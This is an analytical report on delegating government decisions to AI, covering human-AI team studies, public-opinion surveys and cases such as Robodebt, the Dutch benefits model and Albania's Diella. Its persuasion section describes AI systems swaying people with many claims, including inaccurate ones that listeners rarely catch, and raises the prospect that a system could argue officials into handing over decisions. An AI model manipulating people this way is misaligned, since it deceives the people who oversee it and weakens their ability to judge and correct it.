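The best field evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their notes and gave them warnings of possible mistakes, and they could ignore the warnings. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. All the clinicians who answered a survey said the tool had improved their care. Patients' own reports of their recovery showed no clear difference. OpenAI, whose model the tool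 used, also helped run the study. Even so, the tool reduced mistakes by busy staff treating real patients. The study didn't test AI working alone, so it can't show whether the clinicians added anything to the AI.

### When people make the AI's answers worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

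The average combines gains and losses. Adding the AI improved on people's results when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the AI's results worse when the AI was better. The losses were in tasks where people had to choose between options, such as spotting fake reviews, and there were signs of gains in tasks where they had to create something.

Some simple algebra shows why a good AI is hard to improve on. Suppose it is right with probability $a$. A person who checks its answers corrects a share $u$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $v$ of the right ones. Together they are right with probability

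$$a + (1-a)u - av,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{u}{v} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person reviewing its answers improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to replace a right one with a wrong one. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. A person who made last year's system more accurate could therefore make this year's less accurate, even if they are no worse at the job.

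This is the best evidence for the claim that assistive use is not enough, and advocates of a handover could cite it more than they do. Later experiments partly support the claim too. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. In a study by Bean and colleagues of 1,298 members of the public, language models alone named a relevant medical condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used any other method they liked. Those using the models often left out important details when they described the problem, or failed to pick out the right suggestion from the answer.

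Results are better in other tasks. In an experiment with 991 people, Schoenegger and colleagues found that forecasts were about 23% more accurate with help from a strong language model than with help from a weak one. Results seem to depend a lot on whether people know how to question the system and when to believe it. Training and better design might help with both.

Even where AI alone scores higher, a handover is necessary only if officials with AI couldn't handle the problem well enough. The score also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose that letting a wrong order through does 20 times as much harm as overruling a right one. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the required ratio between an official's chance of correcting a wrong answer and chance of spoiling a right one falls from nine to 0.45. An official who was twice as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one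 would still reduce the total harm. Whether to keep people in charge therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst errors are, which experiments on fake reviews can't measure.

### Advice that is persuasive but wrong

People can correct an adviser's mistakes only if they don't believe everything it tells them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how hard it might be to stay sceptical in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's minds by text. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

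The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. After about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still about four points behind it. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

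AI won mostly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

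An official in the same position could hardly tell from how convinced she felt whether the system was right. The AI in these experiments was instructed to persuade, which a ministry's adviser normally wouldn't be, and the people it persuaded were paid volunteers, not experts with a decision to defend. But knowing more about the topic didn't protect people much. The AI's lead over the human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

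Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That drop would matter in an election campaign, but it would help little when a minister signs an order the same afternoon. Requiring the system to submit short memos might help, although in these experiments it would still have been as persuasive as a coached champion.

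Persuasive AI advice weakens the case for using AI to help people decide, because officials who always agree with the system have in effect let it decide. It also weakens the case for handing decisions to AI, because someone has to approve the handover, and the system or the company that sells it could supply the arguments that persuade them.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give the same real problems to three groups: people working alone, people using an AI system, and the system working alone. The second group matters most, because the ministry's realistic alternative to handing decisions over to AI is to have officials use it. To give assistive use a proper chance, the officials would need training with the system, enough time to question it, and a reason to overrule it when they think it is wrong. Otherwise the test would mainly measure the effects of a bad working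 arrangement.

Crisis simulations could be extended in this way fairly easily. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a bargaining game over Greenland and acknowledges that no people played it. It proposes giving policy students or experts the same roles and the same eight possible actions as the models. Adding a group of experts who could consult one of those models would also test how well people decide with AI help, the alternative that an argument for the necessity of letting AI decide has to rule out.

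Simulated outcomes depend on whoever wrote the simulation, however, so the ministry would eventually have to test real decisions. It could start with something small, such as where to send mobile vaccination clinics each week. It could assign districts at random to the three groups, give each group the same budget and data, and count how many people got vaccinated. Everyone would have to agree beforehand on what counted as success, because if one group tried to vaccinate as many people as possible and another tried to reach the poorest, the result would reflect their aims rather than their competence.

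This comparison works for clinics because there are many districts and the results arrive within weeks. It doesn't work for the largest problems, such as climate change, because the climate can't be divided between an AI and people. It is also less reliable for school closures, because closing schools in one district affects infections in neighbouring ones. Advocates of a handover would have to infer from an AI's success in small, repeated decisions that it would succeed in large ones that can't be repeated, and Payne's and Borah's results show how much a model's behaviour can change when it is under more pressure or has more power.

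Rare disasters are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system makes $n$ independent decisions without a disaster, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence. A system that issues sixty regional orders a week makes 3,120 decisions a year. After a year without a disaster, the true rate could therefore be about one in a thousand orders, or three disasters a year. The uncertainty would be greater in practice, because the same system would issue all the orders and could make the same mistake in every region at once.

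## Surveys and experiments on who wants AI to decide

People who think badly enough of current decision-makers might want AI to make collective decisions even without proof that it would decide well. But people who distrust their government may also distrust any AI system it chooses. Surveys can show whether distrustful people are keener on AI. Experiments can also test whether changing how people see a human decision-maker changes their views on AI.

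### A central banker from the other party

In the summer of 2024, for *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should replace the US Federal Reserve in setting the interest rate that influences borrowing costs throughout the economy. Donald Trump, a Republican, had appointed the Fed's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link Powell to either party. People were more willing to let AI set the rate when told that the other party's president had appointed Powell than when told that their own party's president had.

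The experiment kept Powell's record the same for everyone and changed only the information about who appointed him. An ordinary survey could only have compared people who liked Powell with people who didn't, and those groups may differ in many other ways.

DiGiuseppe and colleagues estimate that coming to see Powell as one of the other side raised support for AI by over 45%. This figure is a *complier average causal effect*, which means that it applies only to the people whose view of Powell changed because of what the researchers told them. Others may have already known who appointed him, or not paid attention. To estimate the effect on the people who did change their view, researchers divide the effect on everyone by the share of people who changed:

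$$\text{effect on those who changed their view} = \frac{\text{change in support among everyone}}{\text{share who changed their view}}.$$

Suppose the information raised support for AI from 20% to 23% and changed how a third of people viewed Powell. The effect on that third would be three points divided by one third, or nine points. If 20% of them had supported AI to begin with, their support would have risen by 45% in relative terms. In this invented example, overall opinion shifts only slightly and most people remain opposed, so the same could be true of the reported 45% effect if it is a relative increase.

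The calculation also assumes that the information affected support for AI only by changing how people saw Powell. If reading about a president they disliked made people angrier at government in general, the calculation would exaggerate the effect.

Partisan distrust is different from doubt about competence. A Democrat could think Powell was an excellent economist and still prefer AI because she suspected he would favour Republicans. DiGiuseppe and colleagues suggest that people see AI as less partisan, though somebody would still have to tell it how much unemployment to accept to reduce inflation. People may also find it unusually easy to imagine a machine setting interest rates, because unelected experts already set them and the result is a single number.

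Support that depends on who is in office would also change after each election. The losing side would become keener on AI and the winning side less keen, so partisan distrust would give the strongest motive to the people with the least power to hand decisions over. A government that expected to lose the next election might be an exception, since it could hand decisions to an AI system to keep them away from its rivals.

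### Judging people after thinking about AI

A second experiment suggests that thinking about AI can worsen people's opinions of human officials, even if the officials' behavior hasn't changed. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes how more than 11,000 people in eight European countries judged how likely they were to face discrimination from human recruiters and from an AI system when applying for a public-sector job. Researchers randomized the order of the questions. People who thought about AI first were more worried about human recruiters, while people who thought about human recruiters first were less worried about AI.

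So people thought better of AI after being reminded of human bias, and reminders of AI lowered their opinion of humans. If this also happens outside surveys, a health ministry could lose public confidence without any change in its capacity, because people know an AI alternative exists and compare the ministry with it.

The experiment measured worry about discrimination, though, not whether people wanted AI to decide. The University of Exeter does not give the size of either effect. Changing the order of two questions might also influence the next answer without any lasting effect on what someone believes.

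Research on medicine has similar findings. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024) cites an experiment by Bigman and colleagues in which people became more supportive of AI allocating medical resources after reading about racial and economic inequality in medical outcomes. It also cites Lee and Rich, who found that people with more trust in the medical system trusted a human doctor more than an AI, while people with less trust did not trust either one more than the other.

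The three experiments made people think about partisanship or unfairness. No participants were told that officials lacked the staff or skill to do their jobs, which is the weakness the necessity argument relies on. Researchers could test something closer to the ministry's case by telling half the participants that the ministry had lost its epidemiologists, then asking everyone whether AI should run the epidemic response.

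### Where distrust predicts support

If distrust of government generally made people want AI, surveys should find more support for AI among distrustful people. Mostly they don't.

In *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, König (2022) asked 1,115 Germans about six uses of AI, ranging from routine office work to making decisions in place of politicians and running for office. Only routine office work had average support above the midpoint of the scale. For the two most far-reaching uses, only about 10% of respondents scored at the midpoint or higher.

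König also measured people's satisfaction with democracy, trust in institutions such as parliament and the courts, and alienation from politics. People who were less satisfied with democracy were slightly more willing to let AI replace politicians. Low trust in institutions predicted this willingness only when he left out the other measures of discontent. He found no clear link between any of the three and support for AI that only assists politicians or handles administration. König concludes that people are very unlikely to call for AI to rescue them if their support for the political system declines. But he surveyed people only once, so his data can't show how they would react if their trust collapsed. The article is also from 2022, before most people had much experience of chatbots.

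People's ideas about democracy better predicted whether they wanted AI to replace politicians. Those who valued open disagreement and the ability to challenge decisions were more opposed, as were people with a populist view of democracy, who thought politics should carry out a single will of the people. Support was higher among people who wanted politicians to govern without bothering them, and among those who thought government should deliver whatever most citizens wanted at the time. People who wanted experts to make political decisions were no more supportive of AI than anyone else, perhaps because they were thinking of human experts. The public's respect for expertise may therefore not carry over to machines.

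In the UK and Japan, distrust of the government did not predict greater support for letting AI decide. For *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were also more willing to let AI or robots take decisions for politicians. In the UK there was no significant link.

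In Japan, the link between trust and support was weak. In the simpler of two statistical models, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.05 more points of support on a five-point scale. Someone with the most trust possible would therefore score only 0.3 points higher on support than someone with the least. The British result is hard to interpret because nearly four in five people gave the lowest possible answer. Even if distrust reduced support, those answers could not have been any lower.

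In both countries, people who trusted government more tended to be more supportive of AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, found the same for AI in government offices. Support was fairly high for routine work and lower for decisions that were more complex or required more judgment.

The difference between these surveys and the Federal Reserve experiment may come from who people think would control the AI. In the experiment, AI would take a decision away from someone people had just learned to associate with the other party. A government that adopts AI usually chooses the system and gives it instructions, so people who distrust the government would have reason to distrust its AI too. The survey question about AI taking decisions "for politicians" could mean either that AI replaces politicians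 or works on their behalf.

Researchers could test this explanation by describing the same AI system to all participants and varying only who controls it. If distrustful people rejected it under a minister but welcomed it under an independent court, their objection would be to the minister. In the imaginary health ministry, people who accepted the handover as a check on the minister might stop supporting it once they learned that the minister could change the system's goals.

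An Israeli survey fits the idea that people may want AI as a check on a government they oppose. Gur and colleagues questioned 703 Jewish Israelis in April 2023, during protests against a right-wing government's plan to weaken the courts. People on the left and in the centre, grouped together, rated their warmth towards the government at about 12 out of 100, compared with 49 for people on the right. They also supported using AI in government decisions more, averaging 3.14 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.85 on the right. The difference is small, and both averages are below the midpoint of 3.5.

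The centre-left group also felt warmer towards AI in general, so its members might have supported AI more under any government. Gur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate people's ideology from their opinion of the government. Within the centre-left group, people who felt less able to influence politics were more supportive of AI, which suggests that feeling powerless might matter. But the analysis was designed for 29 possible predictors, and with that many, one or two would usually appear significant by chance. Coldness towards the government was not a significant predictor once the researchers accounted for the other predictors, but it overlaps so much with anger and fear about the government that the analysis might have missed a real link.

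Britain may show the same pattern. In a survey taken a few months after Labour, the main centre-left party, took office, people on the right were more willing to let AI decide. Pickering and colleagues suggest instead that British conservatives may associate AI with economic growth. Repeating the survey once the right returned to power would help distinguish between the explanations. If opposition to the government were responsible, people on the left should then be more willing than people on the right.

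People in more corrupt countries tended to be more supportive of AI making decisions, according to research by Castelo (2023) cited by Gur and colleagues. This gives some support to the view that bad government makes AI more attractive, but more corrupt countries also differ from others in income, population age and experience with technology, so corruption may not be the cause.

People's opinions of AI seem to matter more than their opinions of government. In Germany, general optimism about AI was by far the strongest predictor of support for using it in administration and to assist politicians. In the UK and Japan, people who thought AI was beneficial were more willing to let it make decisions, and people who feared it were less willing. König suggests that good experiences with AI outside politics could make people more accepting of it in government. If he is right, public support for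 delegating decisions to AI could grow without institutions becoming any weaker.

### Thinking AI would decide better without wanting it to decide

A person can think AI would make better decisions than politicians and still not want it to make them. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public views of AI, found a wide gap between these attitudes in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues survey, conducted in 2026 with 1,103 participants from 69 countries. Participants in the survey also respond to one another's ideas.

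| Statement or choice | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% |
| Want AI to make community decisions for them | 3.7% |
| Want a person to make community decisions for them | 8.4% |
| Want AI to help them understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it is more accurate | 65.8% |
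| AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it is more accurate | 70.6% |

At most about a tenth of the people who thought AI would decide better wanted it to decide. But only 12.1% wanted anyone or anything else to make community decisions for them, and about three in ten of those chose AI, so the 3.7% who wanted AI to decide isn't evidence of a strong preference for human representatives. Most people wanted to keep a role for themselves, which is possible in a neighbourhood but much harder when a country has to set travel restrictions every week. The answers are therefore weaker evidence of how people would choose between an AI system and a minister.

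The answers about rules and criminal sentences are more relevant to the necessity argument because respondents were told to assume that AI was more accurate. About two-thirds still thought it should never set the rules. Like Estlund, they did not accept that deciding better gives a right to decide. One of the most common reasons was that people should decide because they, unlike AI, have to live with the consequences.

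Nearly half of respondents said a main barrier to having a say in community decisions was that their views would change nothing, so satisfaction with their influence doesn't explain why they rejected AI. They were more interested in AI that would help them take part. About 77% said they would be more likely to join in a community decision if AI sent them a report on how the decision would affect their household. They also preferred AI to human help in several areas, including decisions on how to spend local taxes, where 47.8% wanted help from AI and 28.0% from a person.

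These percentages don't describe the world's population. The organisation recruited people through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, so everyone needed reliable internet access. About 67% were under 35, and the group was unusually urban. The 1,103 participants were spread across 69 countries, an average of 16 per country, which is far too few to measure opinion in any one of them. Pickering and colleagues found that younger people in the UK and Japan were more open to AI making decisions, so a representative sample might have been less favourable. The gap between the share who thought AI would decide better and the share who wanted it to decide is more reliable than either percentage, because both answers came from the same pool of participants.

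Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of its work in 2025, reports a much higher figure for a similar question, with 58% agreeing that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than *local* elected representatives. Random variation can't explain a gap of 21 percentage points between samples of about a thousand people. An existing downward trend doesn't explain it either, because the organisation's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly in each round between March and August 2025.

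The word "local" may have affected people's answers, or the organisation may have counted the answers differently. For example, if 37% of people had given neutral answers, leaving them out would raise an agreement rate of 36.6% to 58%. The organisation doesn't explain either figure in enough detail to show why they differ. Without more detail, the two figures are not good evidence that enthusiasm for AI has fallen.

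The wording of a well-known European poll influenced its results. In 2021, IE University in Spain announced that one in two Europeans wanted to replace national members of parliament with robots. König explains that the question asked whether people favoured reducing the number of members of parliament *and* giving their seats to an AI, so people who only wanted a smaller parliament had a reason to say yes. Support ranged from about 45% in Germany and the Netherlands to 65% in Spain. When König asked Germans directly about AI taking decisions in place of politicians, he found very little support.

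The human members could also outvote an AI that held only a few seats, so agreeing with the poll's proposal is not agreeing to a handover. A 2019 survey for a research centre at the same university asked whether AI should make important decisions about running the country, and 25% of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between 25% and about half doesn't show that support doubled in two years.

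The Collective Intelligence Project found that people trusted AI chatbots to act in their interests more than they trusted AI companies to do the right thing. So a survey respondent thinking of her own helpful chatbot may feel differently about a government system that a company can alter.

### Legitimacy and the feeling of control

People object to AI deciding partly because of the process, not the outcome. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, showed 572 people in Germany the same European Union budget and randomly varied the description of who had decided it. One group read that EU politicians decided alone, another that an AI system decided alone, and a third that politicians passed an AI system's suggestions.

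People found the process less fair and the budget less acceptable when AI decided alone than when politicians did, even though the budget was identical. They also expected the budget to do less to achieve the EU's goals. When politicians passed the AI's suggestions, people considered the process as fair and the budget as acceptable as when politicians decided alone, but they felt that citizens had less influence.

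The EU was a good test of whether people welcome AI where institutions seem undemocratic. Participants rated citizens' influence at only 1.90 out of 5 even when politicians decided alone, and they thought AI would reduce it further. The participants in the April 2019 experiment were volunteers, and about 59% had a university-level education. Graduates in the UK and Japan tended to be more opposed to AI taking decisions, so this group may have been unusually sceptical.

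People accepted an arrangement in which politicians formally approved what AI proposed. This is less reassuring than it looks, because people who oppose handing decisions to AI might not recognise when it has happened. If a health minister merely rubber-stamped the AI's orders, the public would still see a minister signing them.

Learning that AI makes government dependent on it can change people's minds quickly. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with about 1,200 people in the UK. Participants read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. For each task, they read a randomly chosen description of either human officials doing the work or an AI system doing it with clear benefits. Some descriptions of AI also warned either that the state would lose human skills and become dependent on the system, that people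 would struggle to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could easily see how it reached them.

Descriptions of AI's benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. They also strengthened people's feeling that they and their country had less control, from 4.14 to about 4.50 on a seven-point scale.

The warnings had a much larger effect. The sense of lost control rose to 5.43 when people read about dependence, and the other two warnings had almost the same effect. Trust in government was lower than among people who read about human officials doing the work, even though the descriptions with warnings also included benefits. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI. The paper gives 45.4% both as the share who wanted more AI after reading about human officials and as the share who felt a lack of control, so one of these figures may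 be a mistake, but the averages don't depend on either.

When Wuttke and colleagues warned people that delegating to AI could make the state dependent and erode its abilities, support for delegation fell. Public opposition could therefore slow the feedback loop between weak institutions and AI if people noticed the erosion early enough.

Wuttke and colleagues describe a possible "failure by success", in which AI's benefits appear before its problems. Support for letting AI decide would then be highest while a government could still easily take decisions back, and opposition would grow once its experts had left. Objectors could force a minister to apologise at that point, but rebuilding an epidemiology department, for example, would take time.

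Another limitation of the experiment is that some participants read about the flaws of AI, but nobody read an equally detailed warning about exhausted officials, long delays or inconsistent decisions. That comparison matters most to defenders of a handover, and the Exeter results suggest that such a warning could have made AI look better. A fairer experiment would describe the failings of both AI and human institutions, and the likely harm from each.

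### Public opinion and the officials who sign the contract

Voters rarely decide whether a ministry uses AI. Officials buy the systems from firms, and most people find out later, if at all. Even a perfect measure of public opinion would therefore show only how much people might resist handing decisions to AI. Pickering and colleagues argue that politicians are unlikely to adopt AI in sensitive areas if they expect voters to object. This restraint depends on voters knowing what the AI does.

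Public opposition is also weakest where gradual disempowerment would begin. People are most opposed to AI making rules or replacing politicians, but many accept it for routine work and want its help with larger decisions. A ministry could start with those uses, then let staff leave and stop checking the system's recommendations, without ever having to ask the public to approve AI running the country.

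Officials may also have reasons to delegate or refuse that these surveys don't measure. A minister who dislikes AI but can't hire epidemiologists might accept the company's offer because she has to publish a plan next week. Another might trust AI completely but refuse because she doesn't want to lose power. The Federal Reserve experiment shows that citizens' opinions of a decision-maker can affect their support for AI, but it can't show whether the people in charge of weak institutions are more likely to delegate decisions.

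Researchers could offer hundreds of health officials the same imaginary AI system, randomly telling each one either that their ministry was fully staffed or that it had lost half its experts. If officials who were told about the losses accepted the system more often, that would be evidence that institutional weakness makes a handover more likely. The terms they set would matter as much as whether they accepted. An official who insisted on an end date and the power to overrule the system would be using it to get through an emergency, while one who asked for neither might be giving up the decision permanently.

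## Governments that gave decisions to machines

Some governments have already let machines make or shape decisions about their citizens. Most of these machines were much simpler than the system in the health ministry's case, and one used only arithmetic. The table shows the weakness officials wanted the machine to fix, how much they delegated to it on the five-degree scale, and who found the errors.

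| Case | Weakness officials cited | Degree reached | Who found the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, welfare debts | Too few staff to check every case | Machine decides unless a person objects | Claimants, lawyers, a tribunal, journalists |
| Netherlands, childcare benefits | Failure to stop fraud | Machine recommends whom to investigate | Parents, a lawyer, an ombudsman, journalists, MPs |
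| US, veterans' contracts | Waste, and little time to find it | Machine recommends | Journalists |
| Allegheny County, child protection | Too little time to read the records | Machine recommends, and sometimes decides unless a supervisor objects | Front-line staff, researchers |
| Albania, public contracts | Corruption | Promised that AI would decide, but so far it only assists | No contract decisions to check yet |

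### Debts by arithmetic in Australia

In 2015, the Australian government began a scheme to recover more money from people on welfare benefits, which became known as Robodebt. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office recorded what they earned over the year. Staff used to investigate when the two records seemed to disagree, and got through about 20,000 cases a year. Under Robodebt, software took over most of this work and at its peak sent out about 20,000 notices a week.

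If someone didn't supply payslips, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year:

$$\text{assumed fortnightly income} = \frac{\text{annual income}}{26}.$$

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for the other half while truthfully reporting no income. The formula averages her A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. The resulting debt stands unless she can disprove it, perhaps with payslips from an employer that no longer exists.

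In 2021 Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against the practice several times. The department did not appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished and the scheme went on. The national ombudsman criticised how the department treated people but did not challenge the scheme's legality. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later found that officials had misled the ombudsman.

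Journalists and campaigners collected stories from people with false debts, and a Senate committee held an inquiry. But the scheme ended only after legal aid lawyers took two women's cases to the Federal Court. The department cut the first woman's debt to zero before a judge could rule. In November 2019 the government conceded the second case and stopped relying on averaged income. It later refunded the money and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

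Staff still knew how to check a payslip, so taking the decision back from the machine was technically easy. It took four years because senior officials had reasons not to look for the error. More expertise would probably not have helped much, because some of the department's own experts had already given the right answer.

### Suspected fraud in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority also paid childcare benefits, and in 2013 a scandal over foreign gangs claiming benefits put it under pressure to stop fraud. It had started to use a model that learned from past cases and gave each application a risk score, and officials investigated the applications with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials were not told why an application had a high score, so they had little basis for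 disagreeing with it.

Human decisions did much of the damage. Investigators treated every client of a suspect childminding agency as a suspect. If a parent had failed to pay even a small part of her share of the costs, the authority often demanded back the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Many families lost their savings or their homes. The government has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, but nobody knows how many the model had flagged.

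The Dutch National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on 232 families whose benefits the tax authority had stopped in a single investigation. A lawyer for some of the parents, two MPs and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept asking for documents. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments for years, until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed parliament and the judges as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned the next month.

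The authority stopped using the model in 2020, but compensating the parents has taken much longer. Even if a government withdraws a repayment order in a day, it can't undo the years a parent spent in debt. The health ministry would likewise be unable to give students back a lost school term.

### Language models in American agencies

In early 2025 the Trump administration told US agencies to review their contracts within weeks. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, an engineer from the cost-cutting team known as DOGE wrote a program that asked a language model which contracts the department could do without. ProPublica obtained the code and published its findings in June 2025. The program gave the model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. The model put the value of more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were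 worth as little as $35,000. It marked over 2,000 contracts as dispensable, and ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them.

The engineer told ProPublica that nobody should simply follow his code's output. Officials still had to decide on each cancellation, so the AI's role was to recommend. ProPublica couldn't establish how many cancellations resulted from the model's advice, because officials might have made some of them anyway. That uncertainty would make it harder for a contractor to challenge a cancellation.

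Some agencies want language models to write rules as well. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer had told staff they needed rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect. The department had lost nearly 4,000 employees in about a year, but the reason he gave for using Gemini was speed. US agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, consider public comments and explain the final version, and judges can strike down a rule that lacks good reasons. These steps would catch some of a model's mistakes if people read the drafts and officials don't use the same model to answer the comments.

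Albania's prime minister said that the government was piloting AI tools in its legal departments, according to *Албания подготвя национална програма за изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian news report.

### A risk score that staff could overrule

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has had better results. When someone calls its hotline about a child who may be in danger, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. The county held years of records on many of these families, but screeners had little time to read them. Since 2016 a statistical model has turned the records into a score from 1 to 20, which estimates how likely the child is to enter foster care within two years. Screeners usually treat the score as advice, but the highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor stops it.

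Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University evaluated the tool in 2019. After the county introduced it, screeners identified more of the children who turned out to need further help, without a large rise in the number of investigations. The rates at which the county opened cases for black and white children moved closer together. Screeners did not become more consistent with one another. The county paid for the evaluation but had not hired the evaluators to build the tool.

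A software fault then caused the tool to show some screeners the wrong score for a time, which became an accidental test of human oversight. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. The screeners had evidence that didn't come from the model, because they could talk to the caller and look at the records. The Dutch officials, by contrast, had a score without an explanation, and the radiologists in the automation bias experiment had little besides the image and the suggestion.

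The tool still has serious critics. Its score predicts what the county will do, not whether a child is being harmed, so it can reproduce the county's past mistakes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2022 that screeners' decisions showed a smaller racial gap than the algorithm would have produced on its own. This finding counts against the algorithm and supports keeping people in the decision.

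### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government promised to delegate far more than any of these agencies did. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as the minister for public procurement, the government's purchases from private companies. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). Ministries would hand the system the power to award contracts step by step, according to Firstpost, though the government did not disclose how much human oversight would remain.

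Rama's reason was that people do each other favours. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes him as saying that technology has no friends and doesn't fear reprisals, whereas Albania is "a country of cousins" where fair dealing is difficult. This differs from the usual necessity argument, because an official who gives a contract to his cousin may fully understand the bids. Corruption was also a real problem in Albania. According to Channels TV, the country ranked 80th of 180 in Transparency International's corruption index at the time, and the mayor of Tirana was in detention on suspicion of corruption over public contracts.

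The system does much less than its ministerial title suggests. It began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services, with help from Microsoft, according to Courthouse News in *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025). DW reported that after the promotion, the government gave no details of the system's training data, code or who supervised it.

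On 17 November 2026 the government showed a video in which Diella presented a new system of centralised purchasing (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). A longer report under the same headline gives the script, which includes the government's own figures on the assistant's help with paperwork. Since January 2025 the assistant had handled over 3 million interactions and helped issue more than 160,000 documents. A new version, then 17 days old, was handling about 20,000 interactions a day. It lets people ask for a service in ordinary language and then helps prepare the document they need. The script describes the transformation of procurement as a task still ahead.

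The government is also trying to improve the people and organisations that buy things for it. UNOPS, the UN agency that specialises in procurement and projects, has agreed to spend six months helping to strengthen the state's central purchasing body, according to an undated statement by the Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. At the signing of the agreement, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, announced a target of bringing AI into procurement by the following autumn. If the work with UNOPS succeeds, it will weaken the case for letting a machine award the contracts.

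### What the Albanian court decided

Opposition leaders objected from the start. Sali Berisha, a former prime minister who has faced corruption accusations, asked who would control Diella and promised to go to the Constitutional Court. Thirty-nine MPs from his party then challenged the presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. They argued that the decrees created a new kind of ministry with no basis in the constitution.

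The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, which left the decrees in force (*Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, Albanian Daily News, 2026). The majority ruled mostly on procedural grounds. The decrees applied only to the prime minister and set no general rule that the court could review. The MPs also could not show that they had lost any of their own powers.

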